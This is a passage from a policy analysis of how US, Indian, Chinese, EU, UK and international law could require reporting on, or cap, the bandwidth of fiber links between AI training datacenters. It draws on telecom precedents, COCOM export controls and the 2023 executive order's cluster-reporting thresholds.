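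A similar duty would shorten the delay in annual capacity reports. If the rule made clear that an upgrade is a material change, an operator that lit 30 more wavelengths on January 2 would have to report them by February 1 instead of almost 15 months later. FDD complains that the one-time collection on SLTE has no such duty to update. The annual capacity report will fill part of that gap once SLTE owners need licenses, but it won't show who can change the equipment from outside.

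Frequent reports help most with operators that are honest but disorganized. Operators may fail to answer even simple questions. Wiley lists failure to respond to a 2023 information collection among the grounds for revocation, which suggests the FCC was still missing some replies three years later.

Inspections alone would not solve the problem. FDD points out that companies can configure and maintain some SLTE remotely. An operator that had already installed spare equipment might therefore change a link's capacity without anyone entering the landing station, and an inspector would see the same racks before and after.

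The operator may not know everything that happens on its network. Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign linked to the Chinese state, penetrated at least eight US communications companies, according to US government findings that the FCC cited and FDD repeats. FDD therefore wants license holders to keep auditable records of everyone with physical or remote access to SLTE. An AI regulator could use the same records to see who had changed a link's capacity and when.

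Other companies' records may provide better evidence. An operator adding 30 wavelengths needs 60 optical transceivers, one for each end of every wavelength, and usually has to buy them from a supplier. The supplier's sales records would not prove that the operator had switched the equipment on, but inspectors could use them to learn which building to visit and how many units to look for.

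## Do telecom rules reach private fiber on land?

US telecom rules mostly do not reach private fiber on land. A company that runs fiber between its own datacenters to carry only its own data needs no FCC license for the link and does not have to report the link's capacity. This is because federal telecom law on land mainly regulates common carriers, and a company that serves only itself isn't one. By contrast, India's new telecom law requires permission for private networks as well as public ones, and China controls the circuits that cross its border. The EU and the UK let almost anyone build a network but impose security duties on public networks and some datacenters.

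### Who counts as a common carrier

The Communications Act of 1934, as the FCC quotes it, defines a carrier as anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire" in interstate or foreign communication. This definition is circular, so the courts supplied a test. In two 1976 decisions, both called *NARUC v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit asked whether a company offers its service to everyone who could use it, and whether the customers decide what to send. A company that negotiates with each customer and can turn any of them away is usually a private carrier, unless a law requires it to serve everyone.

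Common-carrier status doesn't depend on a company's size. A rural phone company with 300 customers is a common carrier, but a cloud company that keeps its transcontinental fiber for itself is not. The court also held that the FCC may not assign common-carrier status simply to suit its regulatory goals. The agency therefore couldn't declare Microsoft a carrier to limit the bandwidth between Wisconsin and Atlanta. It would have to show that Microsoft was offering transmission to the public, or that there was good reason to make it do so.

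The same court applied the test to a cable in *Virgin Islands Telephone v. FCC* (1999). An AT&T subsidiary planned to lay a submarine cable between St. Thomas and St. Croix and sell capacity in bulk to other carriers on negotiated terms. The FCC treated the subsidiary as a private carrier, partly because customers had enough alternatives, and the court agreed. The subsidiary still needed a cable landing license, because the 1921 Act covers private cables too. Congress has not passed an equivalent law for fiber on land.

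Cloud companies complicate the test a little because they carry customers' data over their private fiber. A customer who rents GPUs in two datacenters is paying for computing, and the cloud company chooses the route and the speed. If the company also sold plain transmission between any two cities to anyone at a listed price, that service would look much more like common carriage.

### Section 214 and the blanket authority

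According to a 1997 FCC notice, Section 214 of the Communications Act imposes obligations on "common carriers seeking to change their facilities or construct new facilities". A carrier must first obtain a certificate that the public convenience and necessity require the line. Congress wanted to stop phone companies from building redundant lines and charging their customers for them.

Some of the wording in section 214 would suit an interconnect rule. It defines a "line" as "any channel of communication established by the use of appropriate equipment". A fiber strand with no equipment on it is arguably not yet a channel, so lighting dark fiber could count as establishing a line. But the definition excludes a channel made by joining two existing ones, so an operator could connect its datacenters through a third building, over fiber that was already lit, without establishing a new line.

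Section 214 has further exceptions. Carriers do not need a certificate for local, branch or terminal lines of up to ten miles, or for a line within one state unless it forms part of an interstate line. They also do not need one to install or replace equipment, as long as the work is not new construction and does not reduce the quality of service. Even a phone company could therefore increase the wavelengths on an existing fiber from 10 to 40 without a certificate.

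Little of this matters in practice, because carriers no longer apply for domestic lines. In 1996, Congress told the FCC to exempt them from section 214 for "the extension of any line". In 1999, the FCC issued the blanket authority for domestic lines. The rule, which FindLaw's *Authority for all domestic common carriers* reproduces, requires a carrier to get any radio licenses it needs and follow the FCC's environmental rules, but not to tell anyone where the line goes or how much it carries. Under the older procedure, the FCC had to send a copy of each application to the Secretary of Defense and the governors of the states involved.

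The FCC could tighten the blanket authority for carriers. Section 214(c) lets it attach any conditions it judges the public convenience and necessity to require, which could include reports on links to AI datacenters. The agency's April 2026 proposal on Chinese carriers shows that it is willing to reopen the 1999 rule. The proposal would exclude companies on the Covered List and their affiliates from the blanket authority. Because the FCC generally treats a stake of 10% or more as enough to make two companies affiliates, the exclusion would reach well beyond the listed companies. The FCC is also considering excluding every company under a foreign adversary's control, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026) explains.

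But the FCC cannot withdraw a permission that a company never needed. SecurityInfoWatch's *FCC Targets ‘Covered List’ Firms in Telecom Authorization Overhaul* quotes an industry representative who expected the overhaul to have no direct effect on makers of video surveillance equipment because they are not telecom providers, though some are on the Covered List. An AI developer with its own fiber is not a telecom provider either.

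### Three ways to connect two datacenters

Suppose a cloud company wants to connect a datacenter in Wisconsin with one in Georgia. It plans to start with 10 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s each, or 8 Tbit/s in total, and may later expand to 40 wavelengths.

The company could lay its own fiber, but it would need permission from landowners, railroads, highway departments and local governments, who care mostly about trenches, traffic and fees rather than bandwidth. Section 214 does not apply because the company carries nobody else's data for hire.

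Selling spare capacity would only partly change this. In 2019, Facebook set up a subsidiary to sell unused capacity on its American fiber, and said the subsidiary would act as a wholesale provider or, where necessary, as a telecom carrier. But a company can be a common carrier for one service and a private operator for another, so offering other strands for sale did not subject the strands Facebook kept for its own datacenters to regulation.

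The cloud company could instead lease dark fiber. Whether the fiber's owner is a common carrier then depends on whether it offers the same service to everyone. In the early 1990s, the FCC ordered four large phone companies to keep offering dark fiber as common carriers, partly because they had filed their individual contracts with the agency. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in *Southwestern Bell v. FCC* (1994), because filing a negotiated contract did not prove that a company had offered the same service to everyone. The owner's status hardly matters for an interconnect rule, because the lessee installs the equipment, sets the lit capacity, and remains a private user whether or not the owner is a carrier.

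If the company bought lit capacity from a carrier, the FCC would have more authority. The Communications Act lets it demand reports from carriers, investigate how they run their business, and forbid unreasonable practices. It could require a carrier to report every sale of more than 1 Tbit/s between two datacenters. With a good enough reason, it might also be able to require approval for such sales.

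| How the company gets the link | Who sets the lit capacity? | Is that company a common carrier? | FCC approval to go from 10 to 40 wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fiber | The cloud company | No | Not needed |
| Leased dark fiber | The cloud company | No | Not needed |
| Lit capacity from a carrier | The carrier | Yes, if it offers the service generally | Not needed today, but the FCC could try to require it |

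A rule that covered only carriers would be easy to avoid. A carrier could negotiate each large contract separately and claim to be acting as a private carrier, or the customer could lease dark fiber and run it with its own equipment. WhiteFiber already uses dark fiber between its two clusters, and Microsoft built or acquired much of its own fiber. The rule would probably work best on medium-sized customers that cannot justify the engineers and equipment for a private network, which are not the companies an AI regulator would worry about most.

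### Could the SLTE argument extend to land?

The FCC argues that whoever lights a submarine fiber operates the cable and therefore needs a license under the 1921 Act. Dark fiber on land also carries nothing until someone installs equipment at its ends, but the legal argument does not extend to private fiber there, because the Act covers only submarine cables and section 214 covers only carriers.

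The two court decisions that the FCC cites were about fiber on land, but they don't close this gap. They interpreted a rule that, as the FCC quotes it, applies to "any carrier" that has equipment in a local phone company's building and "operates a fiber-optic cable". The judges had to decide whether a company operated the fiber, and the rule already assumed that the company was a carrier. For a private datacenter link, the FCC would have to prove that the company is a carrier.

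The 1921 Act reaches some fiber on land because the FCC treats a submarine cable as ending at its SLTE. Suppose a cable from Spain ends at SLTE in a Virginia datacenter, and an AI developer runs more fiber from there to Ohio. The Act applies only as far as Virginia. If the developer put the SLTE in Ohio instead, the whole route would presumably be part of the submarine cable system. Developers could therefore shorten the licensed part of a route by keeping their SLTE near the beach.

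Furlow (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that licensing a cable's users would let the FCC veto the owner's customers, a power it does not have for any other type of communications infrastructure. If he is right, the FCC would have almost no precedent for licensing the users of private fiber on land.

License conditions offer a narrower route. Google and Meta had to give officials maps of the land network behind their Pacific cable, so cable licensing can already give officials some information about fiber on shore. The FCC might also ask license holders to report the capacity of their onward links. It would have to explain how this promotes the security of the United States, which gets harder the farther the links are from the cable. The condition would not cover developers that have no submarine cable.

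The Communications Act applies to all interstate communication by wire, which includes a private link. However, in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), a case about an internet provider that interfered with file sharing, the D.C. Circuit held that this scope alone does not let the FCC regulate under its general powers. The agency must also tie each rule to a specific responsibility that Congress gave it, and Congress has not made it responsible for AI training.

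Section 706 of the Communications Act also gives the President an emergency power to close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The section makes no exception for private networks. It might support a shutdown of datacenter links in a crisis, but it would be a poor basis for requiring annual reports or permanently limiting link speeds.

### What Loper Bright changes

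Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now use their "independent judgment" about what a statute means. They may still consider an agency's view, particularly one it has held consistently since the law was new, but they don't have to adopt it.

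In 2016, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the FCC and upheld its decision to regulate internet providers as common carriers. When the FCC tried again in 2024, the Sixth Circuit decided for itself what the statute meant and ruled against the agency. Internet providers at least sell transmission to the public. A claim that an AI developer is a common carrier because it lights its own fiber would be much harder to defend, since it conflicts with the phrase "for hire", the 1976 test and decades of FCC practice.

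A company might not have to challenge such a rule right away. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts in civil enforcement cases are not bound by the FCC's interpretation of a statute. It could install the extra wavelengths, wait for the government to sue, and then argue that the FCC had misread the law.

*Loper Bright* left agencies more discretion where Congress expressly grants it. Section 214(c) does this by letting the FCC set conditions "as in its judgment the public convenience and necessity may require". The FCC also relies on a 1953 Supreme Court decision that gave it considerable discretion over what the public interest requires under section 214. The agency would therefore have a fair amount of discretion over which conditions to put on a carrier, but very little over who counts as a carrier.

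Congress could solve most of these problems in a page or two. A new statute would have to do the following:

- Cover any person who lights or controls a datacenter link, "whether or not for hire".
- Cover leased strands, equipment upgrades and joined routes, so that section 214's exceptions do not reappear.
- Cover links within a single state. Two datacenters 40 miles apart in Texas can share a training run as easily as two in different states.
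- Authorize limits on bandwidth in plain words, along with reports and inspections. A court might doubt that a general power to license links includes a power to slow them down.
- Tell the agency to set the capacity threshold and revise it as training methods change. An explicit instruction would help the agency defend a new number in court.

The 1921 Act is a reasonable drafting model because it applies whether or not a cable serves the public. A modern version should also define "operate", which the 1921 Act left undefined.

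### Fiber across the Canadian and Mexican borders

A carrier that serves foreign countries from the United States needs an international section 214 authorization, which the 1999 blanket authority does not replace. In April 2023, the FCC began a broad review of these authorizations and ordered existing holders to submit information once. The FCC's *Review of International Authorizations to Assess Evolving National Security* (2023) proposed that carriers renew their authorizations every ten years, or instead update their information periodically.

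The FCC also sought information about fiber on land. According to the National Law Review's *FCC Proposes More Frequent Scrutiny of International Section 214 Authorization Holders*, it proposed to ask carriers for the location and ownership of the infrastructure they use to serve Canada and Mexico. Applicants would also describe the types of customers they expected to serve. The industry objected sternly to the wider plan.

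The FCC approved the new rules on October 29, 2026 (National Law Review, *FCC Download*, 2026). Existing carriers will have to file a second one-time report with detailed data on the location, equipment and operations of every cross-border facility. Legal 500's *FCC To Implement Sweeping Changes To International Section 214 Framework* (2026) predicts that this report will be much broader and longer than the first. The deadline will be at least 60 days after the requirement takes effect. Later changes to facilities fall under the 30-day reporting duty.

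The definition of a cross-border facility is useful for an interconnect rule because it appears to cover equipment far from the border. *Unpacking The FCC's International Section 214 Overhaul* quotes the definition as covering facilities "up to and including data centers", along with points of presence and private interconnection points. These facilities must serve the Canadian or Mexican border over land and have switches or routers where data enters or leaves the United States. If a carrier's fiber crossed the border at Detroit and met its first router in a Chicago datacenter, the carrier would presumably report the Chicago site, hundreds of miles from the crossing. An AI regulator would want the same approach, because the equipment that sets a link's speed is rarely at the border.

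The rules also affect some companies that the FCC does not license. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes Covered List Restrictions for International Telecom Carriers* (2026) describes a draft under which a carrier with its own facilities would have to ensure that the owner of any other facility it uses does not add Covered List equipment to provide the carrier's service. The adopted version requires a certification to much the same effect, so a fiber owner that wants carriers as customers will have to cooperate. A regulator could similarly forbid carriers from supplying a datacenter link until its user has reported the link's total capacity.

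None of this applies to a purely private link. If an American cloud company ran its own fiber from a datacenter near Buffalo, around the end of Lake Ontario, to another in Toronto, it would not be a carrier and would need no international authorization. It would need a cable landing license, however, if it laid the fiber under the lake, as Crosslake Fiber, which opposed the SLTE rule, has done between Toronto and the Buffalo area. An AI regulator would have no reason to treat the two routes differently, because the datacenters could exchange the same amount of data over either.

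### India and China

India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 replaces an 1885 law that gave the government the exclusive right to run telegraphs and let it license others to do so. Under Section 3 of the new Act, anyone who wants to provide telecom services, or to "establish, operate, maintain or expand" a telecom network, must obtain an authorization. The Act defines a telecom service as any service for telecommunication, so the requirement applies whether or not the operator sells to the public. Running a network without authorization can bring up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 20 million rupees, or both.

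India's government calls a network for the owner's own use "captive". It brought other parts of the Act into force in June and July 2024 but not section 3, and it published draft rules for captive authorizations in September 2025. Until section 3 takes effect, licenses under the old law serve the same purpose. India's older rules also allow a registered infrastructure provider to lease dark fiber only to companies with a telecom license. An AI developer without a license would have to buy lit capacity from a licensed carrier, which would then know how much the developer was using.

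The word "expand" is particularly helpful because it could cover a company that goes from 10 wavelengths to 40 on the same fiber. Officials might reasonably reject that reading to avoid requiring an application every time an engineer adds a transceiver. An interconnect rule would need a threshold for the same reason.

China's strictest controls are at the border. The Telecommunications Regulations of 2000, last amended in 2016, require all international communications business to pass through gateways that the telecom ministry has approved. The large state-owned carriers run these gateways, and separate measures on them took effect in October 2002. In January 2017, the ministry added that companies may not build or lease their own cross-border channels without approval.

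Under the 2017 notice, a carrier may rent an international private line to a company for internal office use, but must keep a file on the customer and explain the restriction. The customer may not use the line to connect with datacenters or business platforms in order to sell telecom services. The notice is less clear about a company that wants to train its own model across datacenters in Shanghai and Singapore, since the company would not be selling telecom services. It would still have to get the line from an approved carrier, which would know the company's name and the speed it had bought.

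This makes cross-border links fairly easy to find and limit, because officials need the cooperation of only a few companies. The government also uses these gateways to censor and monitor the internet, and customers have little choice of supplier. A democratic country could copy the customer register without the rest, though its trade commitments might prevent it from reserving cross-border links for a few domestic carriers. The gateway rules do not cover links between datacenters inside China.

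### The EU and the UK

The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive that member states had to apply from December 21, 2020, relies on a general authorization, which lets a company start running a network without waiting for an individual decision. At most, a country may require the company to notify it first. The Code covers private networks in principle, but most of its duties apply to public ones. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Code with a Digital Networks Act.

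The main security duties are in the NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 18, 2024. It covers providers of public networks, cloud services and datacenter services. They must manage the risks to the network and information systems they use, and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A cloud company's private fiber is one of those systems, so the company must manage the risks to that fiber even though it is not a telecom provider.

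NIS2 has an important gap for AI. Its preamble excludes datacenters that a company owns and operates for its own purposes from the term "datacenter service". A developer that trained models in its own buildings and sold no cloud services might therefore fall outside that category, although it could fall under another. NIS2 also doesn't require anyone to report how fast a link is, so European officials have to rely on the datacenter energy reports for information on bandwidth.

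The UK has had a general authorization since the Communications Act 2003. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 added stricter security duties, which have applied since October 1, 2022 and carry fines of up to 10% of a company's turnover. These duties apply only to public networks and services, so they don't cover a private link between two datacenters.

British ministers have since proposed to regulate the datacenters themselves. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend security duties to datacenters with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the company uses the site only for itself. At Epoch AI's ratio of power to chips, 10 megawatts is enough for about 3,700 GPUs, so the bill would cover any site that matters for large-scale training, whoever owns the fiber and whether or not anyone pays for transmission. The duties concern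 security and incident reports, but a government with a register of these sites could ask each operator which other datacenters its site connects to, and at what speed.

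## Have states ever limited bandwidth itself?

States have sometimes controlled how much communications capacity a network may use, but they have rarely capped the speed of a link. From the late 1960s to 1988, the FCC told American carriers how to divide their transatlantic circuits between cables and satellites, and it compared proposed cables with forecasts of demand. During the Cold War, Western governments refused to sell the Soviet bloc fast fiber equipment, which is the nearest thing to a cap. A 2023 US executive order used network speed to decide which clusters of AI chips companies had to report. These measures dealt with quantity more directly than China's gateway rules or the Pacific Light agreements, which mostly control suppliers and routes.

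### How the FCC divided circuits between cables and satellites

From the mid-1960s, a telephone call could cross the Atlantic by satellite as well as by cable. AT&T, then the dominant American phone company, owned large shares of the cables but leased its satellite circuits from Comsat, a company Congress had created to bring the United States into a worldwide satellite system. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in 1983 that Comsat could originally sell only wholesale service to other carriers. Comsat therefore depended on customers who also owned the competing cables. AT&T had a financial reason to prefer those cables, because regulators let it earn a return on equipment it owned but not on circuits it leased.

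In 1968, the FCC approved TAT-5, a transatlantic cable with 720 circuits, on the condition that the cable and the satellites fill up at the same proportionate rate. For example, if the cable had 720 free circuits and the satellites had 1,200, carriers that needed 480 new circuits would have had to put 180 on the cable and 300 on the satellites, filling a quarter of the free circuits on each. Satellite circuits leased by companies that didn't use the cable also counted toward the satellites' share.

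This formula did not limit the total. If demand doubled to 960 circuits, the carriers could add all of them, as long as they put 360 on the cable and 600 on the satellites. An interconnect rule could use a ratio too, such as a set number of gigabits per second for every thousand AI chips at the smaller of two sites. But the allowance would then grow with the size of that site, which is the wrong direction if the aim is to restrain the largest training runs.

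### Approving a cable that nobody needed yet

The FCC had more control over the total when carriers wanted to build new lines. Under section 214, they had to show that the public convenience and necessity required the line. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order And Authorization* (1984) applied this test to TAT-8, the first fiber-optic cable across the Atlantic. AT&T and other American carriers wanted to open the cable in 1988, with branches to Britain and France. It was expected to cost about $335 million.

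The FCC first used forecasts in which the carriers expected to need 37,000 transatlantic circuits in 1988 and NTIA expected about 33,000. FCC staff put capacity that year at about 50,000 circuits without TAT-8 and nearly 80,000 with it. The carriers later lowered their forecast, and the staff concluded that demand would not exceed the capacity of the other cables and satellites until 1992. The FCC conceded that it would have had difficulty approving the opening of TAT-8 in 1988 on projected demand alone.

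The FCC approved the cable anyway, partly because new satellites might arrive late and earlier forecasts for 1983 had been wrong by as much as 17%. It also expected fiber to lower prices and encourage new data and video services. A delay would have forced the owners to seek new bids, and American firms could have lost their 75% share of the construction work. On the other hand, the FCC had estimated in 1981 that waiting until the end of 1991 would save American carriers at most about $28 million.

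The need test may have discouraged a different cable. European and Canadian phone companies supported laying another analog cable if fiber was not ready by 1988. The FCC saw little need for one, and the companies dropped the idea once the fiber cable, TAT-8, was on schedule. It is hard to tell how much the FCC's opposition mattered, since fiber was also cheaper per circuit.

A regulator of AI datacenters would face the same uncertainty about forecasts, with less time to correct them. It would also have to define "need" for a private company. The FCC could add up expected telephone calls, but an AI developer can always say that more bandwidth would make training faster.

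### Control over the activation of capacity

The FCC's conditions on TAT-8 are more useful for an interconnect rule than its decision to approve the cable. The carriers could build the cable but could activate its capacity only in line with an FCC plan and the agency's policy on dividing circuits. They also needed permission to transfer any of their capacity. The FCC kept the power to reallocate capacity among American carriers, with the agreement of foreign partners where necessary.

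The carriers had to include TAT-8 in a monthly report on their circuits, due by the 20th of the following month. A datacenter operator reporting on this schedule could hide an upgrade for weeks at most, far less than today's annual capacity report allows.

The FCC also regulated equipment that could raise a cable's effective capacity. It counted TAT-8 as 7,560 units, each with a usable 64,000 bits per second. AT&T had developed equipment that could fit five calls into each unit, for a maximum of 37,800 calls, without changing the cable. The order allowed carriers to divide their units this way only if the FCC had authorized them to use the equipment. That rule was stricter than the FCC's new blanket license for SLTE, which appears to allow upgrades without permission.

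AI developers can use DiLoCo, the training method in which sites exchange updates less often, to get more training out of the same connection, much as AT&T's equipment got more calls out of each unit. A regulator that limited only bits per second would miss this gain. It could require permission for the new method, as the FCC did for AT&T's equipment, but software is much easier to hide than equipment in a cable station.

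### Why the FCC stopped

Kwerel and McNally (1986), in a working paper for the FCC's policy office, argued that the agency should let AT&T choose freely between cables and satellites. They accepted that the rules might once have helped establish a worldwide satellite system, but saw little justification for keeping them. They thought the FCC should have paid attention to the cost and price of international capacity instead of how American companies divided the profits. The FCC invited public comments on the paper.

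The FCC stopped prescribing the split in 1988, and a contract seems to have at least partly replaced the requirement. *An Economic Model For International Satellite/Cable Planning* (1989), which describes a model AT&T developed, mentions a recent agreement between AT&T and Comsat on satellite use. The FCC most likely stopped because satellites no longer needed protection and fiber made it increasingly expensive to force traffic onto them. Evasion by carriers did not force the change.

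The rules probably constrained AT&T. Kwerel and McNally objected to them because AT&T could not choose freely, and in 1984 Comsat asked the FCC to continue them. Satellites' share of traffic is weaker evidence. Satellites carried over 70% of Pacific traffic in the mid-1980s, according to the FCC's order on TPC-3, a proposed Pacific cable. But nearly all growth there had to go by satellite, apparently because the existing cables had little room left.

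Enforcement was also easier than it would be for AI datacenters. The FCC dealt with only a few carriers, and AT&T alone had about three-quarters of the American share of TAT-8. All of them were common carriers, unlike an AI developer with private fiber on land.

TAT-8 carried four streams of 140 megabits per second (Mbit/s), or 560 Mbit/s in total. A single 800 Gbit/s wavelength on a datacenter link today carries more than 1,400 times as much.

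### Fast fiber for the Soviet Union

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a group of mostly Western states that restricted sales of sensitive technology to communist countries. Its members agreed on common lists in Paris, and each government then licensed its own exporters. Some limits were numerical. In a White House proposal to COCOM, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, the United States offered to lift controls on computers with a processing data rate of up to 275 Mbit/s, about halfway to the higher limit for China.

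In a study that the CIA later declassified, American analysts judged that the Soviet bloc could probably build 5 Mbit/s fiber systems without Western technology. Export controls on fiber equipment would have achieved little at that speed. They could make a difference only where Western equipment was much faster than anything the Soviet bloc could make.

The trans-Soviet cable was such a case. In 1990, US West, an American phone company, and its partners planned a fiber network across the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that it would connect with European networks in the west and cross the Sea of Japan in the east. The network would run at 565 Mbit/s, about the same as the whole of TAT-8. A US West spokesman described this speed as five to seven years behind the state of the art, but the Soviet Union still relied on copper cables and satellites.

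At a meeting in Paris on June 6 and 7, 1990, Western governments agreed to lift many other restrictions on high-technology exports, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. But the United States opposed the trans-Soviet cable, and COCOM continued to ban exports of the fiber for it. American intelligence agencies feared that fiber would make it harder to eavesdrop on Soviet communications, according to a report on the Federation of American Scientists' website. AT&T and many members of Congress wanted looser rules.

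### How COCOM raised the limits

COCOM loosened its controls in stages. In May 1991, its members agreed on a shorter control list, to take effect on September 1. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*, the White House said the Soviet Union would be able to bring its telephone system up to the American level of the 1980s. The most modern fiber systems remained off limits because they were harder to tap.

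After the Soviet Union broke up that December, the United States proposed rules based on both speed and location. Tech Monitor reported that exporters could supply medium-capacity links between the former Soviet republics, and high-speed links from those republics to the rest of the world. Cables near military and nuclear facilities would still face restrictions, which kept the trans-Siberian part of the project blocked.

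The proposal treated links inside the region more strictly than links leaving it. This makes sense if the main concern was eavesdropping, since Western agencies could probably intercept traffic more easily once it reached other countries. An interconnect rule might also set different speeds for different kinds of link, such as fast connections from an AI datacenter to its customers but slower ones to other large groups of AI chips.

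In March 1992, COCOM members agreed on a general framework for selling more telecom equipment to the former Soviet republics. In June they authorized sales of fiber equipment to modernize the republics' telephone systems, though sales of more advanced technology still needed case-by-case approval, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In November 1993, Western governments agreed to scrap COCOM, the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column reported.

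The restrictions delayed the trans-Soviet project for about two years. Most of the evidence comes from news reports, which are better on dates and motives than on the exact speeds COCOM allowed. The controls ended largely because the political reason for them had weakened. Improving technology had also made them harder to defend, since by 1990 they covered equipment that American companies already considered old.

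### Would export controls work for datacenter links?

COCOM's approach had a practical advantage over a license condition because officials checked the rated speed of equipment before it shipped and did not have to measure traffic in a Soviet equipment room. An AI regulator could likewise require suppliers to get approval before selling large numbers of fast optical transceivers to an AI developer.

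But small equipment is easier to smuggle than the parts for a national fiber network. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes how Soviet-bloc intelligence services worked together before 1990 to obtain specific Western products and blueprints. A cable across Siberia would have needed thousands of miles of fiber and equipment all along the route. An AI developer that already has a dark fiber pair between two nearby datacenters can light 40 wavelengths with 80 transceivers, which would fit in a few boxes.

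Phone companies and cloud providers also buy these units for ordinary traffic. A strict limit on sales would affect far more companies than an AI regulator wants to reach, while a loose one would let an AI developer buy through an intermediary. COCOM accepted damage to civilian telephone service because it was restricting an adversary. A government would find similar damage harder to justify to its own companies and their customers.

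The controls also required cooperation between the main supplier countries. If one country restricted transceivers and others did not, a developer could buy them abroad.

### Network speed as a test for reporting

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of their large computing clusters. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to clusters that were in a single datacenter, had a network of over 100 Gbit/s, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that computing power takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the number format.

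Commerce published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. It kept the limit on computing power but raised the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). Commerce did not explain the new figure. Common network speeds at the time included 200 and 400 Gbit/s, so Commerce may have wanted to exclude older clusters.

Both definitions covered machines that were "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast connection to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct connection. Without this wording, a company could have claimed that a large cluster was several smaller ones because some of its machines had no cable between them.

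The order's reference to a single datacenter left a gap, however. Two buildings a mile apart could train one model together over a link of many terabits per second, and neither would have been a reportable cluster if each stayed below 10^20 operations per second. Commerce's proposed regulation dropped the reference to a single datacenter but still said "data center networking". A company could argue that this meant the network inside a building, not the fiber between two buildings.

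The table shows how this would have affected several hypothetical clusters. In clusters with two datacenters, each datacenter has a 400 Gbit/s internal network, and an 8 Tbit/s link connects them.

| Cluster | Reportable under the 2023 order? | Reportable under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| One datacenter with 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second and a 400 Gbit/s network | Yes | Yes |
| The same datacenter with a 200 Gbit/s network | Yes | No |
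| Two datacenters with 0.6 × 10^20 each | No | Only if the link counts as "data center networking" |
| Two datacenters with 1.2 × 10^20 each | Yes, as two clusters | Yes, as one cluster or two, depending on how Commerce reads the same phrase |

If Commerce had counted links between buildings, a company could have created a reportable cluster without buying any chips. In the third row's example, it would only have had to light the fiber between two datacenters it already owned. An interconnect rule should specify whether that counts as creating a reportable cluster.

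Neither threshold limited bandwidth. A company could exceed 300 Gbit/s by any amount as long as it notified Commerce. The proposal did not specifically require companies to report the bandwidth between sites, although Commerce could have asked about it in its follow-up questions.

### What Commerce would have learned, and when

Under the proposal, companies would have notified Commerce every quarter of any large cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. Commerce would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce expected the rule, which also covered large training runs, to apply to no more than 15 companies at first and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is nearly twice the FCC's estimate for all submarine cable capacity reports, but very large technology companies would have done the work.

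Advance notice would be particularly helpful for datacenter links. The FCC's capacity report covers only the past, whereas a notice filed six months ahead would give officials time to ask what a new link is for.

The legal basis did not depend on common-carrier status. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which let the President demand reports from any person, inspect their premises, and question them under oath to study whether American industry could support national defense. Commerce could have used the same power on a cloud company with private fiber on land. But the power was for gathering information, and Commerce did not claim that it allowed capping the speed of a link.

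On January 26, 2024, Commerce carried out one mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing large AI models. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce finalized its rule, and the proposed quarterly reports appear never to have begun. A later president could try again under the Defense Production Act, but most of that Act expires unless Congress renews it.

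## What does international law allow at the border?

A state may set conditions, possibly including a bandwidth limit, on any cable that enters its territory or territorial sea, but it has very little power over the same cable farther out. An interconnect rule for links that cross a border would therefore have to be enforced mainly at the two ends. The main telecom treaty also lets governments cut off or suspend traffic, while trade agreements may forbid some limits that hurt foreign companies.

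### Freedom at sea, conditions at the shore

Article 87 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) lists laying submarine cables among the freedoms of the high seas, along with navigation and fishing (United Nations, 2015). No state may claim sovereignty over the high seas, and article 112 entitles every state to lay cables on the seabed beyond the continental shelf. The United States has not joined UNCLOS but generally accepts its rules on cables as customary law.

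The continental shelf usually extends at least 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state has the sole right to exploit the shelf's natural resources. Under article 79, in the United Nations' *Continental Shelf*, it may not impede the laying or maintenance of cables there, although it may take reasonable measures to explore the shelf and exploit its resources. The article requires the state's consent for the route of a pipeline but not for that of a cable. However, a 1993 Brazilian law requires the government's consent for the course of cables too, according to a list of national laws from the International Law Association.

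Article 79(4) preserves the coastal state's right to set "conditions for cables or pipelines entering its territory or territorial sea", but doesn't specify what those conditions may be. The US government recognizes this right in *Submarine Cables*, a summary by its ocean agency, NOAA. *Submarine Cables and Pipelines Under International Law* (2026), by a committee of legal experts at the International Law Association, goes slightly further and concludes that nobody may lay a cable in the territorial sea without the coastal state's prior consent.

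Suppose an AI developer wants to connect datacenters in Portugal and Brazil with a cable that crosses Senegal's continental shelf. Portugal and Brazil could each refuse to let the cable land unless its lit capacity stayed below 8 Tbit/s. Senegal could not impose such a limit, even if it considered the link dangerous. If the route passed within 12 nautical miles of the Senegalese coast, Senegal could also set conditions, but the developer could avoid them by moving the route a few miles out to sea.

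This division of powers suits an interconnect rule fairly well because a wavelength needs working SLTE at both ends, so either government could limit the link's speed without the other's help. If Portugal allowed 40 wavelengths and Brazil allowed 10, the link could use only 10.

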